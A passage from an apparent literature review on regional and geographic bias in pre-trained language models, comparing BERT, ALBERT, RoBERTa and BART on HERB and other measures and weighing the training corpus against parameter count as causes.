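| BART | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

All four classifiers label more posts as hateful when the writer claims to be from Mexico rather than Ireland. BART has the smallest difference and ALBERT and RoBERTa the largest, which agrees with HERB. This is weak evidence, since BART and BERT are only two posts apart and a different pair of countries might reverse their order. Still, the apparent conflict between BART's HERB score and its behaviour in the hate-speech test could come from how Li and colleagues counted the changes.

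### Do scores of pre-trained models predict bias in applications?

Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it tests the pre-trained model directly, as HERB does, and extrinsic if it tests an application, as the hate-speech test does. They have often assumed that the two kinds of measure correlate, but most of the evidence from fine-tuned models is against this.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied word embeddings, an older technology than BERT that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They made some embeddings more biased and others less so, then built applications on them, hundreds of models in all. The intrinsic scores did not reliably correlate with bias in the applications. One test, detecting Spanish hate speech against migrants, was fairly close to regional bias, and it also showed no overall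 positive correlation.

The two kinds of measure were weakly correlated partly because they used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or no correlation for hate-speech detection.

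In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 pre-trained models, including RoBERTa-base and the same version of ALBERT that Li and colleagues scored. One of their intrinsic measures, which resembles HERB, uses templates like "The [group] is ___" and calculates how much the results vary between groups. For racial groups, its correlation with bias was 0.73 in one set of hate-speech classifiers but −0.37 in classifiers for a different dataset of toxic comments. Because the correlation changes sign between two such similar tasks, the measure isn't much use for predicting which model will be fairer.

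These are all correlations. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, intervened directly on RoBERTa-base by adding random noise to its embeddings, applying a debiasing method, or skipping pre-training. They then fine-tuned each version to identify people's occupations from online biographies or to flag toxic comments. The bias after fine-tuning hardly changed. However much debiasing they applied, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

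The fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than pre-training did. In the toxic-comment task, a 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3 percent rise in harmless comments wrongly flagged. A large rise in the pre-trained model's negative associations with the group accompanied a rise of only 3.7 percent in wrongly flagged comments. Pre-training still had some effect, since skipping it slightly reduced the typical bias in this task.

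If the same holds for hatespeech18, it would help explain why RoBERTa and BART ended up closer together. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same forum posts, so both could have learned the same associations. The comparison of ratios is rough, though, because HERB measures distances between vectors and the hate-speech test counts changed labels.

Bias may carry over more strongly when people prompt a large model with written instructions than when they fine-tune it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured bias in the same way before and after prompting. The correlations were at least 0.94 for gender in a pronoun task but as low as 0.42 for nationality in question answering. The researchers calculated these correlations within each model, so a high one means, for example, that the occupations a model links most with men stay the same after prompting.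 A ranking like HERB's would need evidence that models with higher intrinsic scores are also more biased in use, which these correlations don't provide.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, made that comparison between models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones. But when it assessed applicants with identical records for jobs, university places and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. Across eight current models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a real link, and the study tested class rather than region, but the result gives no reason to trust association scores as a guide to decisions.

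BART's HERB score is therefore evidence about the associations in the pre-trained model, but it's a poor basis for predicting that a hate-speech filter built on BART will treat Mexicans and Irish people alike.

### Nationality in CrowS-Pairs

Intrinsic measures also disagree with each other. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that many are incompatible and that even changing the template can alter the result. The same problem affects newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. It is therefore worth checking whether another measure of regional bias ranks BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa in the same order as HERB.

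*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is the most convenient benchmark. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. In one pair, either "Chinese" or "American" people "are known to eat a lot of gross things". The score is again the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the more stereotypical sentence.

Nangia and colleagues masked the words that the two sentences in a pair share, one at a time, and compared how well the model recovered them in each sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala repeated this on different checkpoints and added both versions of their unmasked likelihood measure. The table gives the results for the 159 pairs about nationality.

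| Scoring method | RoBERTa | ALBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, Nangia and colleagues | 66.0 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Masked, Kaneko and Bollegala | 66.7 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| Unmasked likelihood | 58.5 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Unmasked likelihood, weighted by attention | 61.6 | 55.3 | 56.6 |

RoBERTa has the highest score in every row, and ALBERT is second in three of the four. This order matches the plain distances rather than the main HERB scores. The agreement is somewhat encouraging because CrowS-Pairs, unlike HERB, tests whether a model leans towards stereotypes that Americans recognise.

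But the differences are small. In the top row, RoBERTa's lead over BERT comes from five pairs out of 159, and the sampling error on each score is about four percentage points. The four rows also use the same pairs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Another problem is that both teams used the base size of BERT but larger versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, so BERT's low scores could be due to its size. The sentences have also drawn criticism. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) reports that Blodgett and colleagues examined the CrowS-Pairs data in 2021 and found only 3 percent of the samples admissible.

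Results for other kinds of bias give some independent support for ranking RoBERTa as more biased than BERT. *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2023) applied five measures to CrowS-Pairs and to StereoSet, a similar dataset covering gender, profession, race and religion. BERT was the least biased model on all five measures, and RoBERTa was the most biased on all but one. None of these comparisons includes BART, whose score matters most to Li and colleagues' argument.

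## The case for the training corpus

Text on the web and in books covers some countries far more fully than others, and a language model has no other source of information about them. An uneven corpus is therefore the obvious candidate for the cause of regional bias. The best evidence for this comes from studies of geographical erasure, which compared how often country names appear in a corpus with a model's predictions. There is less evidence about association bias, the kind HERB measures.

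### Which countries models underpredict

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) measures the probability that models follow prompts such as "I live in" with each of 127 country names. It rescales these probabilities to add up to one and compares them with each country's share of the world's English speakers, since the models were trained mainly on English text. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, gives "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

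A country counts as erased if its share of English speakers is more than three times the probability the model gives it. The model's total erasure is

ER = Σ tᵢ × log(tᵢ / pᵢ)

Here tᵢ is country i's share of English speakers and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that country. The sum includes only the erased countries, so a model that erases none scores zero.

The hypothetical country with 8 percent of the world's English speakers and a predicted probability of 0.2 percent has a ratio of 40. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.08 × 3.69, or about 0.30, to the total. A country with 0.1 percent of English speakers and the same ratio adds only 0.004. The logarithm makes the measure sensitive to relative error, so small countries count, but the weighting means that neglecting a large population raises the total more.

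The threshold of three is a mathematical convenience that makes the erasure score roughly equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all 127 countries. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The wording of a prompt can change the result, so Schwöbel and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase "I am from", kept 16 versions, and varied the subject ("She lives in", "You live in") to get 955 prompts. They ran these on ten models with between 117 million and 20 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, the larger GPT-NeoX, and two of OpenLLaMA. Of the 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one model, and five of those (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) were erased by all ten.

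The population figures are rough. Many are self-reported, and the figures count people who know a little English together with fluent speakers. Much of central Africa has no figures at all. But an error in the count of Pakistan's English speakers would have to be enormous to explain a discrepancy like GPT-2's.

### Counting countries in the Pile

GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so researchers can inspect their training data. Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often the Pile mentions each country, giving more weight to the parts repeated during training. They then calculated erasure for three pairs of distributions.

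| Distribution | Compared with | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX's predictions | English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| Country mentions in the Pile | English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX's predictions | Country mentions in the Pile | 0.08 |

The score of 0.08 in the bottom row makes it unlikely that the two scores of 0.46 match by coincidence, with the Pile neglecting one set of countries and GPT-NeoX another. A score that low means that the model rarely gives a country much less probability than its share of mentions.

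The training penalty gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that in some corpus "I live in" is followed by "Canada" 90% of the time and "Pakistan" 10% of the time. A model that gives Canada a probability of 0.9 and Pakistan 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives Canada 0.2 and Pakistan 0.8, in line with the two countries' English-speaking populations, has an average penalty of 1.47. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the model towards those frequencies even when they differ from the population shares.

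Schwöbel and colleagues call this a correlation because they didn't train a second model on a rebalanced Pile. It is stronger evidence of a cause than most correlations, though, because there is no obvious way for an outside factor, such as a country's wealth or its number of internet users, to affect a pre-trained model except through the text. It is still unclear which feature of the text matters. The counts include every mention of a country, whether in a war report or a recipe, and the number of people who write about living there might matter more.

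A further experiment showed that erasure is fairly easy to undo. Schwöbel and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 for five epochs (passes through the training prompts), using the erasure score as the penalty. Erasure fell sharply, even for pronouns the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning, though it fell less for new verbs. The model became about 5 percent worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. So brief training with a different objective can override country frequencies that a model absorbed from its corpus.

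GPT-NeoX's erasure is 0.46 or 0.08, depending on what its predictions are supposed to reflect. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who claims erasure has to specify this standard, which they call "base knowledge", and a better alternative to the output. GPT-NeoX's predictions closely match the Pile (0.08), but measured against the world's English speakers (0.46), they badly underrepresent several countries, as does the Pile.

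### What happens to rare country names

GPT-NeoX generates text from left to right, unlike BERT. The best evidence for BERT comes from *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), which traced how the frequency of a country's mentions affects several parts of the model. They estimated how often each of the 193 UN members appears in BERT's corpus, using a 2020 copy of Wikipedia and BookCorpus.

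The training corpus first affects the tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary from common strings of letters. If the corpus rarely mentions a country, the country's name is less likely to get its own entry in the vocabulary.

| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average mentions | Average GDP (billions of dollars) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 | Uzbekistan |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 | Comoros |
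| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 | Grenada |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 | Eswatini |

The second row looks out of place because it includes two-word names such as "United States". Even with these names included, frequency explains 38 percent of the variation in the number of tokens. Frequency also has a correlation of 0.82 with GDP, so the countries whose names BERT's tokenizer splits are mostly poor. The pattern is clearer for cities. Among cities with one-word names and more than 100,000 people, 53 of 64 in the United Kingdom have their own token, compared with one of 89 in Nigeria (Lagos).

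Countries mentioned less often in the training data are also slightly less distinct inside the model. Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between BERT's internal representations of the 134 single-token names, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of countries and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. The effect persisted when every country appeared in identical sentences, but frequency explains only 8 or 9 percent of the variation.

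BERT represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) found in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* that these representations are more spread out for frequent words. The representations of African country names occupied a region with about 85 percent of the radius of the region for North American ones. A plausible reason is that Canada appears in many more kinds of context than Chad in the training corpus, so BERT has learned to distinguish more of them.

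The last effect is on prediction. Zhou and colleagues hid the country name in 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 countries, checked whether the model could predict it, and grouped the results by GDP.

| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Richest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% |

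BERT made some odd mistakes. It predicted China, India and Brazil for "The poorest country in the world is ___". It also failed to name Ghana as the country that grows the most cocoa, although "Ghana" is in its vocabulary.

More training text did not close the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries. RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text as BERT, yet it was nearly three times as accurate for the richest quarter of countries as for the poorest, compared with 1.6 times for BERT. Adding text probably helps little if the new text also has little coverage of the same countries. The comparison between the models is imperfect because the test used names that are single tokens for BERT, and RoBERTa's tokenizer may split some of them.

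Zhou and colleagues also trained BERT for four more epochs on Wikipedia sentences mentioning 20 randomly chosen countries, with 1,000 sentences for each. Accuracy rose from 32 to 45 percent on those countries and fell from 32 to 29 percent on the others. The 20 countries' share of all BERT's guesses rose from 18 to 44 percent. The architecture, tokenizer and starting parameters were the same before and after, so this is direct evidence that text about a country affects how often BERT predicts it.

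Rare names could push the HERB score in either direction, so a more uneven corpus won't necessarily raise it. A rare name can add distance between two places that the model otherwise treats alike, as with the invented cities of Quillodin and Ostrel. But if a model treats rare countries as nearly interchangeable, it will probably link them with much the same adjectives, which brings their vectors closer together. A model that had learned one vague stereotype for all of Africa could get a low score for the continent.

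### Tracing associations to documents

Country counts can't show where a particular association came from. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) investigated this for food and clothing in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, using OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times, then did the same for clothing.

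For every item the model produced, they searched Dolma for documents from which the model could have learned to associate the item with a culture. A document generally qualified if the culture and the item appeared close enough together for the model to process them at once, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. They calculated the share of documents mentioning the item that qualified for each culture. If this share was far higher for one culture than for the rest, they classed the association as memorised. Biryani met this criterion for some cultures, but roast turkey did not.

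By this measure, OLMo had memorised 46 percent of the food items and 26 percent of the clothing. It had memorised more items for cultures that appear often in Dolma, and none for some that appear rarely. For these, the model tended to name generic items, such as chicken or a T-shirt, or items from a better-documented culture, such as kimonos for Korean neighbours.

This finding is closer to what HERB measures than the erasure results are, because it concerns what a model associates with people from a place. It suggests that the corpus supplies specific associations for well-covered places, and that the model's associations for other places have little basis in it. But it is again a correlation, and it comes from a single model. Food is also a favourable case, because many documents state what Japanese people eat and very few state whether they are shrewd.

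The corpora also favour some regional varieties of English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", in six pre-training corpora and found that all six favoured the American forms. The six included BERT's two sources, BookCorpus and Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia copy was newer than the one BERT was trained on. Where American and British spelling differ, the American spelling had an average share of 87 percent in BookCorpus and 73 percent in Wikipedia.

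The same American lean appeared later in the process. Most of the tokenizers Nayeem and Rafiei tested split British forms into more pieces than American ones. British forms were also harder for ten checkpoints from five model families to predict, even in pairs of sentences with equal numbers of tokens. StableLM-2, from a British developer, splits all these words exactly as GPT-4 does, and 74 percent of its answers to factual questions leaned American. Nayeem and Rafiei didn't change the corpus and retrain a model, so they can't separate the text's effect from the tokenizer's. But the tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from text, so a corpus can affect a model through its tokenizer.

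Appearing frequently in the training corpus does not always make a name easier for a model to recognize. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out names of places, people and foods from short texts in Arabic and English. In the Arabic texts, Llama 3.3 identified 96 percent of Western place names but only 81 percent of Arab ones. In the English texts, it identified nearly all of both.

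Naous and Xu then counted the Arab names in a large collection of web pages. Models generally did best on names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times, and accuracy fell for names that appeared more than a million times, especially in Arabic. Many of these frequent names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a rice dish, but in Arabic it also means "flipped", so much of the text containing it has nothing to do with food. A raw count of mentions can therefore overstate how much a model could have learned about the thing named. Names like "Chad" and "Jordan" cause a milder version of this problem in English.

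### Training BERT on biased sentences

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the training text and measured HERB again. For each of their 112 descriptions, they took the 20 template sentences with the highest likelihoods, 2,240 in all. They hid the place names and trained BERT for 20 epochs to restore them. BERT's overall HERB score rose gradually from about 2.35 to about 2.5 thousandths.

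Training text can therefore change the score even when the objective and parameter count are fixed. The rise of about 6 percent is small compared with the differences between models, since RoBERTa's score is 39 percent higher than BERT's. But BERT was trained on fewer than 45,000 short sentences in this experiment, counting repeats, compared with 256 million longer sequences in pre-training. The result therefore doesn't show how much a whole corpus of differently biased text would change the score.

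It's also unclear what BERT learned from these sentences. Li and colleagues call the sentences toxic, but they chose them by likelihood alone, and the list of descriptions includes compliments. A sentence's likelihood also depends on how easily BERT recovers the place name, so the same few names may well have ranked highest for "bald", "shrewd" and "loyal". In that case, the training would mostly have made BERT more likely to predict those names after "People in", and the score could have risen without any change in what BERT associates with the people who live there.

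The training sentences also used the same template as the test. Training another copy of BERT on the same 2,240 descriptions, with places chosen at random, would have been a useful control. If that copy's score had risen as much, the biased pairings would not have been the cause.

### Dialects, where RoBERTa and BART agree

RoBERTa and BART have very different HERB scores, but they behave alike on a different kind of test. In *Quantifying the Bias of Transformer-Based Language Models for African American English*, Salutari, Ramos and colleagues (2023) compared how well models predict words in two varieties of spoken English. African American English has its own grammar, such as the use of "be" for a habitual state in "I be okay with it". The African American English transcripts came from interviews with 48 people raised in Washington, DC, and the standard American English transcripts came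 from everyday conversations across the United States.

Salutari and colleagues hid each word in turn and noted where the right word came in the model's ranking of candidates. The error is 1 − 1/rank, so it is 0 if the right word came first, 0.5 if second and 0.9 if tenth. The last two columns give results for 50 African American English sentences with distinctive uses of "be", before and after the team rewrote them in standard grammar.

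| Model | African American English | Standard American English | Distinctive "be" sentences | Same sentences, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 0.497 | 0.441 | 0.589 | 0.408 |
| RoBERTa | 0.536 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.458 |
| BART | 0.613 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.556 |

BERT did better on standard American English, while RoBERTa and BART did better on African American English. Salutari and colleagues suggest that the training corpus is responsible. They list RoBERTa and BART as trained on the same 160GB of text. It includes web pages shared on Reddit, so it probably contains more informal English than the books and encyclopaedia BERT was trained on.

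We would expect this grouping if the corpus mattered most, and the grouping makes it a little more likely that BART-base was trained on RoBERTa's corpus. But RoBERTa and BART also use the same type of tokenizer, which could produce the same grouping.

The rewritten sentences cast doubt on whether RoBERTa and BART favour the dialect itself, because all three models predicted the sentences much better in standard grammar. RoBERTa and BART's advantage on the full set of African American English transcripts probably comes from something else, perhaps the topics, the interview format or how the transcribers wrote things down. The training corpus could still be why the models respond differently to those features.

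In *Regional Bias in Monolingual English Language Models*, Lyu, Dost and colleagues (2024) found that BERT's word embeddings also vary subtly between places where English is most people's first language, even when their cultures are usually considered similar. They warn that results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to text from a region such as New Zealand. *LIBRA* (2025) tested models on New Zealand material and found that all of them handled its non-English words poorly, which is easy to explain if such words are rare in the training text. The same study rated BERT and RoBERTa as more biased than ALBERT, whereas HERB rates ALBERT as more biased than BERT, so the ranking depends on the measure here too.

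### What frequency leaves unexplained

The main objection to the corpus explanation is that RoBERTa's HERB score is 5.6 times BART's, although the two models may well have been trained on the same text.

The erasure results could still stand, because the corpus constrains erasure more tightly than it constrains association bias. Erasure depends on how often a country's name appears, and even the rarest names in BERT's corpus typically appear thousands of times, which is enough for almost any model to learn their frequency. HERB depends on combinations of a place and a description. Its 112 descriptions and about 250 countries and territories give 28,000 combinations at the country level alone, and a sentence like "People in Eswatini are shrewd" probably appears nowhere in the corpus. A model has to extrapolate from loosely related text, and two models can do this differently. So the corpus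 may largely determine which countries a model underrepresents but leave open how unevenly it associates descriptions with them.

If this reply is right, RoBERTa and BART should have similar erasure scores despite their different HERB scores, which would be easy to check. Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa on country names but not BART, and Schwöbel and colleagues tested neither. The two models do resemble each other in the dialect results, but this fits the prediction only loosely because those results concern a third kind of bias.

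Frequency also explains the biases that models share better than the biases on which they differ. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better than Others* (Dunn et al., 2024) found that two families of models served people in the United States and the United Kingdom well and people in South and Southeast Asia poorly. It reports that both families had largely the same skew, and that social, economic and geographic factors could not fully explain it. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* (Decoupes et al., 2025) found that ten widely used models consistently over-represented Western countries and under-represented several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions. The ten included encoders and decoders, so the pattern isn't specific to one architecture.

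Models probably share these gaps because their corpora do. But if every corpus mentions France far more often than Haiti, by roughly the same ratio, that ratio can't explain why one model's bias score is several times another's. Li and colleagues were trying to explain differences between four models. They concluded that the corpus isn't the main factor, which could be true of those differences even if the corpus is the main reason all four models are biased.

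Some geographic biases appear only after pre-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pre-trained models with the chat versions that the same companies made by training them further. Each model was asked which side had acted more justifiably in 79 invented disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down another's military aircraft. Six of the seven pre-trained models were close to neutral about China, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had been trained mostly on Chinese text. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

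In six of the seven families, further training moved the model's view of China in the direction you would expect from the developer's home country, though with so few families this could be chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pre-trained models might also have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't bring out. Still, the Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply inherits its geopolitical sympathies from its pre-training corpus. Further training can't explain the HERB scores, because Li and colleagues measured BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and BART before any had taken place.

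## The case for parameter count

A model with more parameters can store more detail from its training text, which could reduce or increase regional bias. A larger model might learn enough about Eswatini to distinguish it from its neighbours, or it might learn faint stereotypes that a smaller model misses. The best evidence comes from model families, which developers release in several sizes with otherwise similar training. Within these families, greater size doesn't reliably close geographic gaps and sometimes widens them. However, few studies of these families measure association bias.

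### What four models can say about size

Among the four models that Li and colleagues scored, the larger ones tend to have lower HERB scores. Spearman's rank correlation expresses how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, which is 4, so n(n² − 1) is 60. In the table, rank 1 is the smallest model or the lowest score. Plain distance is the score without the hierarchy.

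| Model | Parameters | Rank by size | Rank by HERB | d² | Rank by plain distance | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12 million | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| BERT | 110 million | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| BART | 140 million | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | | | 18 | | 14 |

The correlation with size is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8, for HERB and 1 − 84/60, or −0.4, for plain distance.

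Four models are too few for either correlation to establish or rule out an effect of size. They have only 24 possible orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other, so a result this strong would occur by chance a third of the time. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in twelve, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. Removing BART also flips the correlation for plain distance from −0.4 to +0.5.

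The four models' parameter counts are also poorly suited to testing the effect of size. ALBERT's is low because its layers share weights, and the other three are between 110 and 140 million. Li and colleagues base their argument against size on RoBERTa and BART, but these models are nearly the same size, so comparing them can't show how bias changes when a model is three or ten times larger.

### Locating places on a map

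Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested whether larger models contain better information about where places are. They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places and recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of the place name. They used 80 percent of the places to fit a linear formula, called a probe, that converts this vector into a latitude and longitude, and tested it on the other 20 percent. If the probe's predictions are accurate, the vector must carry information about location, even though nobody trained the model to give coordinates.

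Accuracy rose with size in both encoder families such as BERT and left-to-right families such as GPT-2. Size wasn't the only factor, since BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as Pythia-1B, which is three times larger.

Larger models also have longer vectors, which give a probe more numbers to use. To test whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues lengthened each vector by attaching a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so accuracy probably wouldn't have risen even if the longer vectors did explain the improvement.

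Godey and colleagues studied geographic inequality mainly in the Pythia models, which allow a fairly clean comparison because all sizes were trained on the Pile. As size increased, the average error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't shrink significantly. The Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure economists use for income inequality, rose. They conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

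This conclusion depends on measuring inequality in relative terms. Suppose a small model has average errors of 8 for one country and 4 for another, and a larger model has errors of 5 and 1. Both errors have fallen by 3, so the gap is still 4, but the Gini coefficient has doubled. Someone who cares about the worst-served country would prefer the larger model. The tendency for errors to be higher in the south also weakened slowly with model size, which suggests slightly less bias in larger models, even though the Gini coefficient of the same errors suggests more.

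Godey and colleagues also counted country names in an extract of the Pile and found 15 million matches. Places in frequently mentioned countries had somewhat lower errors, except in the smallest Pythia model, where the correlation wasn't statistically significant. A very small model may be too inaccurate everywhere for the imbalance in its corpus to show. If so, size and corpus interact, and the bias can't be attributed entirely to either one.

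### The same countries do badly at every size

A model's ability to locate Kampala doesn't help it much in predicting the English that people write there. Dunn et al. tested how well models predict local English, using tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries. They assembled 86,186 samples, each containing one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, so that the topics would be similar everywhere. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, for three sizes each of OPT and BLOOM, which are left-to-right models, with between 350 million and 3 billion parameters.

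The pattern hardly changed with model size. Scores from the three OPT models correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, and even between OPT and BLOOM the correlations were mostly in the upper 0.80s. Only the smallest BLOOM model was an outlier. In the largest OPT model, perplexity was 1.17 standard deviations below average for the United States and 1.06 above average for India.

However, Dunn et al. standardised each model's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them, and a correlation ignores differences in spread anyway. Their result means that small and large models do badly on the same places, but it doesn't show whether the disadvantage grows or shrinks with model size. Two models' scores can have a correlation of 0.99 even if the gaps between places are twice as wide in one model as in the other.

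Geographical erasure seems similarly persistent, since all ten of Schwöbel and colleagues' models erased the same five countries, whatever their size.

Generated text can also be uneven in how often it refers to powerful countries. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) identified the units inside a model that respond most strongly to news about a given country. They then boosted those units while giving the model a prompt about a second country, such as "However, in Spain". They repeated this for pairs drawn from 67 countries, which produced about 112,000 sentences per language, and linked the people, places and organisations in the sentences to countries.

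About 11.5 percent of these references were to the United States, although 246 countries appeared. In all eight languages, the ten most common countries took up a larger share of the generated text than of the real news stories. This suggests that models can exaggerate an imbalance, though the comparison was with recent news rather than the models' training text. Faisal and Anastasopoulos used only one size each of GPT-2, BLOOM and a multilingual model called mGPT, so their results can't show whether a larger model would exaggerate more.

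### Stronger stereotypes about German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to HERB, tests which adjectives a model links with people who speak a regional dialect. It pairs each of 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with a version in standard German.

In Bui and colleagues' association task, a model gets descriptions of two writers and assigns each of ten adjectives, such as "scholarly" or "sloppy", to one of them. In the decision task, it writes a short profile of each writer and then recommends, for example, which of them should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. The score is 1 if every choice follows the stereotype of dialect speakers, −1 if every choice goes against it, and 0 if there is no pattern. They ran both tasks in two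 ways, naming the dialect or only showing a passage written in it.

The study compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families: Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion). Testing six traits in each family gives 24 comparisons for each version of each task.

| Task | Information about the dialect | Statistically significant differences | Larger model more biased |
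|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Name | 19 | 14 |
| Association | Sample text | 20 | 18 |
| Decision | Name | 18 | 17 |
| Decision | Sample text | 22 | 22 |

In total, the larger model was more biased in 71 of the 79 significant comparisons. All 79 come from the same four pairs of models, so they aren't independent. But the increases were often large. For example, when the decision task used sample texts to test for the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated, the standardised effect rose from 0.46 to 1.15 in Qwen, from 0.67 to 1.02 in Llama, from 0.75 to 1.00 in Gemma and from 0.15 to 0.57 in Aya.

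Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models' greater knowledge of the world amplifies subtle biases such as the one against German dialects. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against standard German with random errors added, so odd spelling alone doesn't explain the bias.

Part of the increase is less worrying, because the score partly reflects ability as well as bias. A model that can barely process the passages or the task will choose almost at random and score close to zero. Some smaller models may therefore look fair because they can't recognise the group they would otherwise stereotype. This makes little difference to a Bavarian speaker who uses the larger model.

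All eight models had also received further training to follow instructions. Within a family, that training may have differed between sizes, so these results can't isolate what happens in pre-training.

### American answers to local questions

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) included models that had only been pre-trained. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. Someone who asks in French might want the answer for France, Switzerland or Haiti, but probably not the US one.

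The global bias score is the share of responses that include the American answer, minus the share expected because other countries sometimes have the same answer. Across 32 models, these shares averaged 50 and 26 percent, giving a score of 0.24. Among open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, larger models consistently scored higher, both before and after instruction training. This is some of the best evidence that size can increase geographic bias during pre-training.

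This definition of bias is fairly broad, however, because it includes responses that give the correct local answer and merely add the American one. These were more common, at 17.5 percent, than responses that replaced the local answer with the American one, at 6.5 percent. Instruction training raised the bias score largely by making models list more answers, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Larger models might also score higher because they list more answers.

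Mor-Lan and colleagues also named the country in the prompt. Among models that answered more than 70 percent of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.64. As with the Gini coefficient, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If one model gives the American answer in 6 of its 30 errors and a better model does so in 4 of its 10, the share doubles from 20 to 40 percent even though the better model makes fewer such errors.

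### Mixed results for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

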